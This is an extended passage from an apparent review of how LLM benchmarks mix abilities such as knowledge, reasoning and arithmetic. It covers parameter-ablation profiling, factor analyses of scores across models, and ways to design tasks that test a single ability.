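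Accuracy sometimes rose slightly when an ability was disabled. This happened on LogiQA when the disabled ability was factual knowledge, quantitative reasoning or understanding of relationships, and on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, when it was temporal reasoning or understanding of relationships. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge can lead a model to wrong answers on LogiQA, where the passage contains everything needed. They put the gains on LogiQA at one to two percentage points, but the lowest score in their table, −0.0098, implies a gain of at most 0.74 points. The gains on WinoGrande are below a tenth of a point. Changes this small could easily be noise, although *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that some neurons hurt a model's performance on a task.

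### Are the questions and profiles sound?

To check the questions, Kim and colleagues asked ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, to label 50 each. The volunteers chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, and between 74% and 100% of the time for individual abilities. This shows that people can tell which ability a question is mainly about, but the questions still have some coupling between abilities. The question about Alice's apples mainly tests arithmetic, but a model also has to read English, follow a short story and pick one of four options. The gradient scores will pick out parameters that help with any of these.

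Kim and colleagues also profiled Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and compared the three models on each benchmark using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The results ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. They take this as broad agreement because every value is above 0.5. But by the published formula, two unrelated profiles, each made of ten evenly distributed random numbers and rescaled in the same way, would have an average similarity of roughly 0.8. The reported figures are therefore little evidence that the models share a profile.

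### Did the zeroing remove one ability?

CommonsenseQA's joint lowest score was for commonsense reasoning. Perhaps its name is misleading and its questions depend more on other abilities. Or perhaps the zeroed parameters weren't specific to commonsense reasoning, and the score reflects general damage to the model. The same doubt applies to the arithmetic parameters, because zeroing them had a below-average effect on GSM8K, whose problems require calculation.

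Part of the contrast between GSM8K and NQ-Open arises because the formula measures the loss as a fraction of the starting score. Accuracy fell by similar amounts, 3.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.3 on NQ-Open, but Llama started with only 17.9% on NQ-Open, so it lost a much larger fraction of its score there. Even so, a procedure that removed only arithmetic should hardly affect trivia.

Zeroing the same number of MLP parameters at random would show how much of each fall in score comes from damage in general. Kim and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the effect of random damage is hard to guess because it varies between models. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found that random ablation did limited harm in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while removing a small set of "keystone" neurons made performance collapse. But in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional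 Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model got much worse at logic problems even when the researchers disabled attention heads at random.

The keystone neurons also show why a random comparison isn't enough. Disabling parameters that every task needs would do far more damage than disabling random ones, but that wouldn't make those parameters specific to arithmetic. Li and Subramani (2026) used a stricter test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, they found the parts of a model that contributed most to its answers. They then compared how much accuracy fell when they disabled those parts with how much it fell when they disabled the parts important for the other five tasks.

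When Li and Subramani disabled attention heads and whole MLP blocks, disabling a task's own parts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's, depending on how they chose the parts. With individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. However, the important neurons varied greatly between examples, and those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the set for any one example. Kim and colleagues zeroed individual parameters, which are even smaller than neurons, so their selections could be specific. But Li and Subramani studied models with only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and their result for neurons doesn't replace a direct test of the parameters in Benchmark Profiling.

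### Evidence that abilities are separable

Other recent work supports the idea that models have partly separate abilities, but suggests that isolating them requires more careful methods. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ranked the parameters of five models by their importance for GSM8K alone. Zeroing the top-ranked parameters destroyed performance on mathematics, but also on MMLU and on RACE, a reading test.

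They then spared any parameter that was also among the most important for MMLU or RACE. Zeroing the remaining mathematics parameters still removed nearly all mathematical ability, including on sets they hadn't used to choose the parameters. MMLU and RACE scores fell only about as much as when they zeroed the same number of parameters at random. In the smallest Llama model they tested, the mathematics parameters were less than 2% of the total. Mathematics is a small part of MMLU, though, so the average MMLU score could have stayed fairly level even if the model failed every mathematics question.

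*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that some models have neurons that matter for all seven tasks it tested, and that removing these from each task's list of important neurons leaves neurons specific to that task.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which tests six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, whereas the questions in Benchmark Profiling are not paired in this way. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between the two versions and affected the answer. Both versions require the same reading and have the same format, so this comparison should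 largely exclude neurons that serve only those purposes.

Han and colleagues disabled a neuron by replacing its activity on one version of a problem with its activity on the other version. Disabling the top 0.1% of neurons for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language and weaker for physical and social reasoning. Abilities can therefore be largely separate inside a model even if stronger models tend to be better at all of them. But factual knowledge wasn't one of the four domains, so the study doesn't show whether a model's knowledge is separate from its reasoning.

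### Knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, come closer to answering that question. They divided the weights in three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B into components and estimated how much the model's error, averaged over a large sample of text, would change if each component changed slightly. Components that many kinds of text rely on have a large effect on this average, while components used for only a few narrow purposes have little. The researchers removed the low-effect components and retested the model:

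| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit impaired recall but largely spared logical reasoning, which supports testing the two separately. However, it also impaired arithmetic. On one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its accuracy on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

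This could also explain the odd result in Benchmark Profiling. If arithmetic and factual recall both depend on narrowly used parts of a model, disabling the parts used for one might really damage the other. The ability called "quantitative reasoning" would then include something closer to memory, and a mathematics benchmark would be a doubtful measure of reasoning unless the model had a calculator. However, Merullo and colleagues edited only one family of language models, and arithmetic and recall could be sensitive to the same kind of damage without using the same mechanism.

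Studies that observe models without disabling anything are less conclusive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared activity in Qwen2.5-7B on 24 benchmarks. Much of the apparent difference between benchmarks in early layers depended on how the question text ended, and it shrank when the researchers added "Answer:" to every question. They found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with or without this addition.

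Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from a model's internal state before it replied. In Qwen, the classifier beat always choosing the most common option by 69 and 22 percentage points on two knowledge benchmarks, and by 18 and 11 points on two reasoning benchmarks. A larger gain on the knowledge benchmarks is expected, since models often reason as they write their answers, but most of the difference comes from one knowledge benchmark, SciQ.

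Studies agree less about where in a model the abilities are located. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, places knowledge mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that GSM8K depends heavily on middle and deep layers. But Christ and colleagues found that the parameters used for mathematics were spread fairly evenly through the layers of a small Llama model.

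*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports patterns of internal activity that shift four models between reasoning and recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such patterns can be used to distinguish reasoning from recall, but examines whether they stay the same after further training. If they don't, researchers would have to repeat any audit that relies on them whenever a developer retrained the model.

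### Using the method on a new benchmark

Benchmark Profiling does not yet show what MMLU measures. MMLU wasn't among the ten benchmarks tested, and the three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model might solve the same questions differently. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, so only the companies that make the leading closed models can apply it to them.

This check takes a modest amount of computing time if the designer has an open model. Kim and colleagues took about 25 minutes on eight data-centre processors to find the parameters for one ability. Before trusting a profile, the designer should test each damaged model on fresh questions for all ten abilities. If disabling arithmetic lowers scores on the arithmetic questions much more than on the other nine sets, and much more than random zeroing does, the profile is worth using. If it lowers scores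 on all ten sets about equally, the profile shows only how sensitive each benchmark is to general damage to the model.

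## When different abilities rise and fall together across models

Separating abilities in a benchmark may be wasted effort, even if they are largely separate inside a model. If models that know more facts almost always reason better too, a test that mixes knowledge with reasoning will rank models in nearly the same order as a test of either one. A designer could then take months to write pure reasoning questions and get nearly the same ranking that MMLU already gives. This is the main objection to minimising coupling, and a good deal of evidence supports its premise that abilities rise and fall together across models.

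### The case for a single dimension

The first studies borrowed factor analysis from research on human intelligence. Ryan Kearns recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a broad collection of language tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. With so few models, the factors fitted the scores poorly. The factors also overlapped. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning.

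Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, nine of which they assembled from MMLU questions. Every test correlated positively with every other, at an average of 0.73. They had expected to find four abilities: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. But a statistical model with those four abilities produced impossible estimates. The statistical model that fitted acceptably had one general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, and a weaker factor that the knowledge and reading tests shared. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

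Part of this gap between models and people comes from measurement noise, which weakens correlations. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less noise than a person's. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

The lowest correlation in their data, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same MMLU subject, elementary mathematics. They picked one set to test quantitative reasoning and the other to test mathematical attainment. Both sets are short, which makes the scores noisy, but correcting for this raises the correlation only to about 0.44. A strong general factor can evidently coexist with large differences between questions on one topic.

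Later studies also found a dominant dimension. Kearns reports that in 2024 Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, captured about 80% of it. The first three components together captured 96.7%.

For *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) analysed results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They used item response theory to select the 858 most informative of 28,632 questions. From a model's answers to these, they could reconstruct its score on each benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and its average over all six with an error of 0.58 points. A single factor behind the six benchmarks correlated at 0.94 with the total score, so the benchmarks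 clearly overlap a great deal. But Kipnis and colleagues estimated just one ability for each benchmark, so they could not show whether any one of the six mixes several abilities.

If benchmarks measured distinct abilities, scores should correlate much more strongly within categories than between them. Epoch AI found only a modest difference, with a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related.

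Different abilities may rise and fall together because language models all begin by learning to predict text from the internet. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, hypothesise that this shared objective dominates performance on very different benchmarks, whatever training comes later, so a single ability may be enough to describe a model. Their experiments are about detecting faulty questions and don't test this hypothesis directly.

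The hypothesis is also incomplete, because correlations describe how models differ from one another, and an objective that all of them share can't explain why some do better than others. An obvious possible cause of these differences is scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used in training.

### Why scores can correlate when abilities differ

Correlated scores don't necessarily mean correlated abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) recalls the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 objection that Spearman's general factor can appear simply because different tests draw on overlapping processes, even if no general ability exists. Benchmarks that mix abilities create this kind of overlap, so the two halves of MMLU could correlate at 0.965 even if recall and reasoning were unrelated. Using such a correlation to dismiss concerns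 about coupling would be circular, because coupling may have produced it.

Abilities themselves can also correlate because they have a common cause, above all scale. Suppose that a model's knowledge equals its scale plus an independent part, and that its reasoning equals its scale plus another independent part. Each independent part has a standard deviation of 0.6. If scale has a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between knowledge and reasoning is

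*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + 0.6²)

Across models ranging from tiny to giant, *s* might be 3, which gives 9/9.36, or 0.96. Among models of similar size, *s* might be 0.5, which gives 0.25/0.61, or 0.41. The table shows the practical effect, assuming that scale and both independent parts follow bell curves.

| | Models of very different sizes (*s* = 3) | Models of similar size (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between knowledge and reasoning | 0.96 | 0.41 |
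| Chance that the better reasoner of two models also knows more | 91% | 63% |
| Chance that the model with the higher average is the better reasoner | 96% | 82% |
| Standard deviation of the gap between a model's knowledge and its reasoning | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The gap between a model's knowledge and its reasoning is just as large in both groups. It looks negligible in the first group only because the differences in scale are so much larger. A high correlation between knowledge and reasoning therefore doesn't show that individual models are equally good at both.

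The second group is often more relevant, since a customer is more likely to choose between recent models at a similar price than between a giant model and a tiny one. Age can have the same effect as size. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain some of the high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ, such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

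### Taking scale out of the general factor

Kearns tried to separate scale from ability with a statistical method called the structured capabilities model. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, taken from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and the multiple-choice subtasks ranged from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm.

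Model size alone predicted 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted from each score the part that model size predicted.

An ordinary factor analysis explains each score by a few abilities plus an error specific to the subtask. The structured capabilities model also treats the number of parameters, *n*, as an influence on every ability:

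ability *k* = *w*ₖ × log *n* + a remainder

adjusted score on subtask *i* = the sum over all abilities of *L*ᵢₖ × ability *k*, plus an error

Here *w*ₖ is how much ability *k* grows with model size, and *L*ᵢₖ is how much subtask *i* depends on ability *k*. The adjusted score is essentially log((score − *c*) / (1 − score)), where *c* is the expected score from guessing. The adjustment accounts for scores levelling off near *c* and 100%, even though an ability can keep rising.

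In the ordinary analysis of unadjusted scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variation, and the next for 16%. The structured capabilities model instead gave three main abilities, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first matters most for simple counting, reading tables and parsing formulas, and the second for logical steps and subtleties of meaning such as sarcasm. The third matters for tracking changes over many steps and appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a proxy for size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general ability is best explained the same way.

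One of Kearns's comparisons casts doubt on this. A version that used the adjusted scores but left out size also had three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Adjusting the scores therefore broke up the general factor, and adding size barely changed the result. Size also still predicts between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three abilities, so they aren't independent of scale.

The structured capabilities model fits the data well. Its comparative fit index is 0.978, where 1 is perfect and psychologists regard 0.95 as excellent. The version without size fits slightly better, at 0.984, but the version with size does better on two standard criteria that penalise complexity.

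Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. For each subtask in turn, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, fitted the prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and applied it to the top 20%. The structured capabilities model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. It predicted better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the reduction in average error is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask.

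The study has other limits, several of which Kearns acknowledges. The subtasks are contrived and all come from one collection, and the models are all open. The analysis is observational, so it can't show that size causes the abilities. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text.

The fall in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence for the common-cause argument, because it doesn't depend on how the factors are divided. Researchers can't repeat this calculation for leading commercial models, since developers mostly keep parameter counts secret, but they can use release dates instead. Krakauer did this with 19 models and five benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did it with 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Figures in the next table can be compared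 across a row but not down a column, because the three studies measured the general factor differently.

| Study | Common cause removed | Measure of the general factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Parameter count | Average correlation between subtasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variation benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

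In each study, removing the common cause weakens the general factor but leaves most of it in place. The remainder might reflect better data or training methods, which neither size nor date fully captures. It might also reflect coupling in the benchmarks, or an ability that really is general. Zhu adds that the part linked to release date includes real progress and is not simply an error to remove.

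### Is the general factor fading?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around the beginning of 2024 and has since declined. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. The decline coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. This training may have made reasoning ability less correlated with recall.

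Four models are too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. By then the best models were also close to full marks on GSM8K, so the remaining differences were small and may have been partly noise.

Negative correlations between benchmarks after the general factor is removed are weaker evidence of specialisation than they look. Krakauer subtracted the general factor from models' scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not the models specialise. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. The remainders for MATH and GPQA, two hard tests, correlated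 at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval at 0.53, though both figures come from only 19 models.

Larger samples from 2026 suggest that the general factor among frontier models is about as strong as it was two years earlier. In Zhu's analysis of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026, the average correlation between the 12 benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues found about 80% in 2024, with older models and different benchmarks. Some of Zhu's 96 configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard but covered 156 distinct models, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks.

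The 2026 data also suggest that a single score per model omits some information about its abilities. Zhu found that four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using tools over many steps, didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu then predicted each one from the other 11 benchmarks, first using a single general factor and then using three factors. With the statistical methods that predicted best, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The same methods also predicted the other eight benchmarks better with three factors. The gain is small, though, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees.

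Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found similar results in a much wider collection of 84 frontier models and 133 benchmarks, although only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared, and using two factors rather than one gave better predictions of scores the researchers had hidden. Results from five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five cover quite different tasks, including expert science questions, competitive programming and abstract visual puzzles.

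Predictions that are off by about four points can still show roughly where a model stands, which is all Zeng and Papailiopoulos want from them. But they would often be too imprecise to rank the leading models. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the top 15 models in Stanford HAI's report were all within about four points of one another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that predictable scores don't make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can still show where a model fails.

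### Models that break the pattern

A single average is most likely to mislead when something other than scale has changed a model's abilities. Training a model to reason can improve its reasoning without a matching gain in knowledge, which the demand ratings suggest still depends mostly on size. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, can have a similar effect. DeepSeek's small distilled Qwen models may reason unusually well relative to their knowledge.

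Specialised models are another exception. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much smaller component in benchmark results, jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high on this component do well at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, but less well at vision and mathematics than their general capability would suggest. The component was only borderline significant, but a customer who wants to automate office work and one who wants help with geometry might still reasonably choose different models with the same average score.

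Such exceptions can be invisible in a correlation. In the example with widely varying sizes, suppose one model is average in scale but has a reasoning ability 1.2 above average and a knowledge ability 1.2 below. It has the same overall average as a model that is ordinary in both. If it joined a thousand ordinary models, the correlation between knowledge and reasoning would still be 0.96, and the average would still rank most of the models well. But someone who relied on that average to choose it for its knowledge would get a model whose knowledge is two standard deviations below what is expected for its scale.

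Predictions from other benchmarks don't fully solve this problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that the reliability of a prediction depends partly on whether the data include similar models. A model with an unusual combination of abilities may have few similar models in the data. Developers are particularly likely to face this difficulty, because a new training method may improve one ability without changing the others. An average score that worked well for last year's models can't reliably show which ability the new method improved.

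A high correlation between scores on a narrow task and average scores across a large leaderboard is weak evidence that the task is unnecessary. It would be more useful to compare a few contrasting models, such as the same model before and after reasoning training, or a small distilled model and a larger ordinary one with the same average. If a new reasoning task gives the second pair clearly different scores, it provides information that the average doesn't. If the scores are the same, the benchmark designer should check whether the questions still depend on knowledge before concluding that the two models reason equally well.

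## Building a task around one ability

It is easier to keep unwanted demands out of a task while writing the questions than to correct for them afterwards. The designer can remove the need for outside knowledge, remove meaning that a model could use as a shortcut, generate new questions by rule, vary one difficulty setting, and score the answers without a judge. Each choice has a drawback, usually that it replaces the old demand with a new one.

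bAbI, which Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released in 2015, was an early attempt to do most of this. It has 20 sets of questions, each aimed at one skill, such as counting, simple deduction or finding a path. A program simulates a small world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and describes the events in simple English. A story might say that Ana picked up the ball and then walked to the kitchen, and the question would be where the ball is. The answer takes two facts from the story and almost nothing from outside it. Other sets require one fact or three, and a program can mark every answer. A system passed a set if it got 95% of the questions right.

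bAbI aged quickly. Each set came with training questions from the same simulation, and within two years a neural network designed for such stories had passed all 20 sets after training on 10,000 examples of each. This was weak evidence that it could reason about any other kind of text. In 2018 Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton trained models on the stories without the questions. On 14 of the 20 sets, these models still got more than half of the answers right, so the simulation must have left patterns that made many answers predictable.

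### Remove the need for outside knowledge

A designer can choose a task that needs no special knowledge or supply the knowledge with each question. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *KOR-Bench*. They wrote 125 rules by hand, altering familiar ones so that they would not match anything common in training data. They also wrote ten questions for each rule. They call the reasoning "knowledge-orthogonal" because the answer should depend on the supplied rule, and background knowledge should only help the model apply it. The table gives the length of the rules in each category and the accuracy of three models from 2024.

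| Category | What each rule supplies | Average length in characters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | A new mathematical symbol | 51 | 88.4% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Logic | New logical rules or concepts | 1,549 | 67.2% | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| Cipher | A new way to encrypt or decrypt text | 2,437 | 33.2% | 42.8% | 82.8% |
| Puzzle | The rules of a puzzle | 473 | 14.8% | 16.8% | 36.8% |
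| Counterfactual | The workings of a fictional world | 4,573 | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| **All questions** | | | 59.0% | 58.0% | 72.9% |

When a task supplies the rule, models have to read it instead of recalling it. The reading seems to have caused these models little difficulty, since they did best in the category with the longest rules, although those questions are also multiple choice, which may have helped. To check that the rules matter, Ma and colleagues gave models the questions alone, and the models often struggled. Any designer can run the same check, and if scores stay high without the rule, the models are getting the answers some other way.

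KOR-Bench still mixes several abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are one point apart overall, but Claude is 15 points ahead on logic and GPT-4o is 10 points ahead on ciphers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that most of the puzzles need several abilities together, and the operation questions assume familiarity with ordinary mathematics. They also gave 16 models the solutions to five ciphers that models often got wrong, one step at a time. The models made relatively few mistakes when encoding text or dividing it into parts, but failed almost every time they had to rotate a grid, or fill or read one in a special order. A model that understands a cipher's rule may therefore still score low because its spatial reasoning is poor.

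The operation questions also leave little room to measure improvement, since one model already scored 93.2% on them in 2024, whereas no model passed 37% on the puzzles. The benchmark's results were most similar to those of reasoning benchmarks, particularly MMLU-Pro, but similar results don't show that two benchmarks test the same abilities.

A designer who supplies rules must also decide whether those rules should match what a model already knows. If the earlier question about the piano prints the real rules of contract law, a model can answer from the rules or from memory. Suppose the question instead describes an invented country where a posted acceptance takes effect two days after posting. Ben's acceptance, posted on Thursday, now takes effect on Saturday, a day after Ana's withdrawal reaches him, so there is no contract. A model that relies on the real law will wrongly answer that there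 is a contract, and the designer can tell from this answer that it used memory. KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions include a wrong option of this kind, which is true in real life but false in the story. o1-preview chose it 5.2% of the time, and some small models without chat training chose it more than 30% of the time.

An invented rule that contradicts the real one also tests whether the model can set aside what it knows. A rule on a subject the model has no prior beliefs about would avoid this, but it would no longer expose models that answer from memory. The better choice depends on whether the designer counts resisting familiar answers as part of the ability being tested.

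### Remove meaning that invites shortcuts

Even if a question needs no outside facts, a model may be able to produce a plausible answer from words that usually occur together. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text, using tasks in which relying on these word patterns leads to the wrong answer. They described invented languages in plain English, without any examples, and asked models to write in them.

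One task uses pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first version, the model writes an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt lists the rare pairs but still asks for an ordinary story. In the third, the model must write in a new language built from the pairs. In GPT-4o's typical story, the listed pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs in the first version, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. Listing the pairs in the prompt was not enough to make the model use them. Llama, the only model tested that had no training to follow instructions, hardly used them even in the third version.

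Another task requires the model to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and end the added verb in "-qw". Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, and the models tended to choose related verbs here too. When Zimmerman and colleagues told them to choose an unrelated verb, all five model configurations chose verbs less similar to the main verbs.

These tasks weaken one kind of shortcut but add another difficulty, because unfamiliar strings break into many more tokens than English words do. Models tended to do worse on tasks whose answers broke into more tokens. Writing in rare letter pairs involves one main instruction, yet most models did worse on it than on the verb tasks, which involve two or three. The hardest task was a translation into numbers and punctuation that shares no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning turned on had a median similarity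 to the answer key of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two other models scored zero. A zero could mean that a model did not understand the rule or that it could not write the answer in unfamiliar symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues consider the comparison of difficulty exploratory, partly because they scored different tasks in different ways, and they don't recommend the tasks as benchmarks.

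### Generate fresh questions by rule

A fixed set of questions can leak into training data. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, which appeared in unrelated contexts. That is reassuring, but nobody outside the companies can search the data behind closed models, and the check is out of date as soon as the tasks are public. KOR-Bench's 1,250 questions are also fixed, so they could leak too. Ma and colleagues plan to add adjustable settings, such as different cipher keys, so that one rule can produce many questions.

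A program that writes new questions for every test prevents models from memorising the answers. It also computes each answer as it builds the question, which avoids wrong answer keys like those found in MMLU. But new questions from an old program can still be familiar in form. The system that passed all 20 bAbI sets had never seen the test questions, but it had seen thousands like them.

Current models show signs of a similar problem. In ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, wrote simpler tasks in which the model applies a stated rule to rows and grids of digits and counts the digits of one kind. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 do better on ARC-AGI-2 than their results on a separate counting test would predict, but each fails at least one of the simpler tasks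 with a count of only four. Dai and Fan suggest that these models may have adapted to the way ARC-AGI-2 presents its grids, but they have not tested this by changing the presentation alone. A cautious designer would occasionally change the format of a generated test as well as its content.

### Vary one difficulty setting

If every question is the same apart from one setting, such as the number of steps, the designer can report the level at which a model starts to fail. Unlike a percentage score, that level doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. The designer can also raise the setting as models improve. KOR-Bench has ten questions of varying difficulty for each rule, but no common scale for measuring how much harder one question is than another.

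The setting may change several things at once. A longer chain of reasoning usually comes with a longer text, and a model may fail because of either. In one of Dai and Fan's tasks, the model counts how many times a digit appears in a row of mixed digits. They vary the number and length of the distracting stretches so that the model can't infer the answer from the length of the row. But the model must then also tell the target from the distractors, which it would not have to do with a row of identical digits. In their test of six open models, mixing items in this way reduced accuracy to between 10% and 48%, at counts that the same models handled easily when every item was identical.

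### Score without a judge

Desai and colleagues found that a shared judge can make unrelated benchmarks rank models alike, which is a good reason to mark answers with a simple program. KOR-Bench extracts each answer with scripts and uses mathematical software to recognise different forms of the same expression. Zimmerman and colleagues chose rules based on features a program can count, such as the ending "-qw". They treat the results as a lower bound, since a model may follow a rule in a way the program misses.

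Automatic scoring limits which abilities a test can cover. A program can check an answer about whether Ana and Ben have a contract, but not whether an argument that the law is unfair is any good. Automatic scoring also requires the model to follow an answer format, and the designer has to control for that extra demand. It is most convincing when the model has to produce a single number, because the model has no options to choose from and little chance of guessing correctly.

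### A worked case: counting identical items

Dai and Fan's counting test follows all five steps. The model must count how many times the letter "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and reply with one whole number. The test needs no knowledge beyond how to count, the sequence has no meaning, and a program generates it. Only the number of items changes. The model sees each length once, starting from one, and cannot use tools such as a calculator or a programming language. Only the exact number is correct. A model that has lost count but can narrow the answer to 20 values will guess right about 5% of the time.

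The result is the model's *counting capacity*, the length beyond which exact answers stop being the majority. The first mistake would be a poor measure, since in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. Instead, Dai and Fan try every possible cut between a region where the model is usually right and one where it is usually wrong. For a cut after the first *k* of *n* lengths, they calculate

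log-likelihood = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of correct answers before and after the cut, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the corresponding success rates. *p*₁ must be above one half and *p*₂ below it. The capacity is the cut that gives the highest value.

Suppose a model answers once at each length from 1 to 100, and the best cut comes after length 60. If 58 of the first 60 answers are right, and 4 of the last 40, the success rates are 97% and 10%, and the log-likelihood is −21.8. A single success rate of 62% for all 100 lengths would give −66.4. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than ln *n*, which is 4.6 for *n* = 100. The improvement here is 44.6, so the model's capacity is 60.

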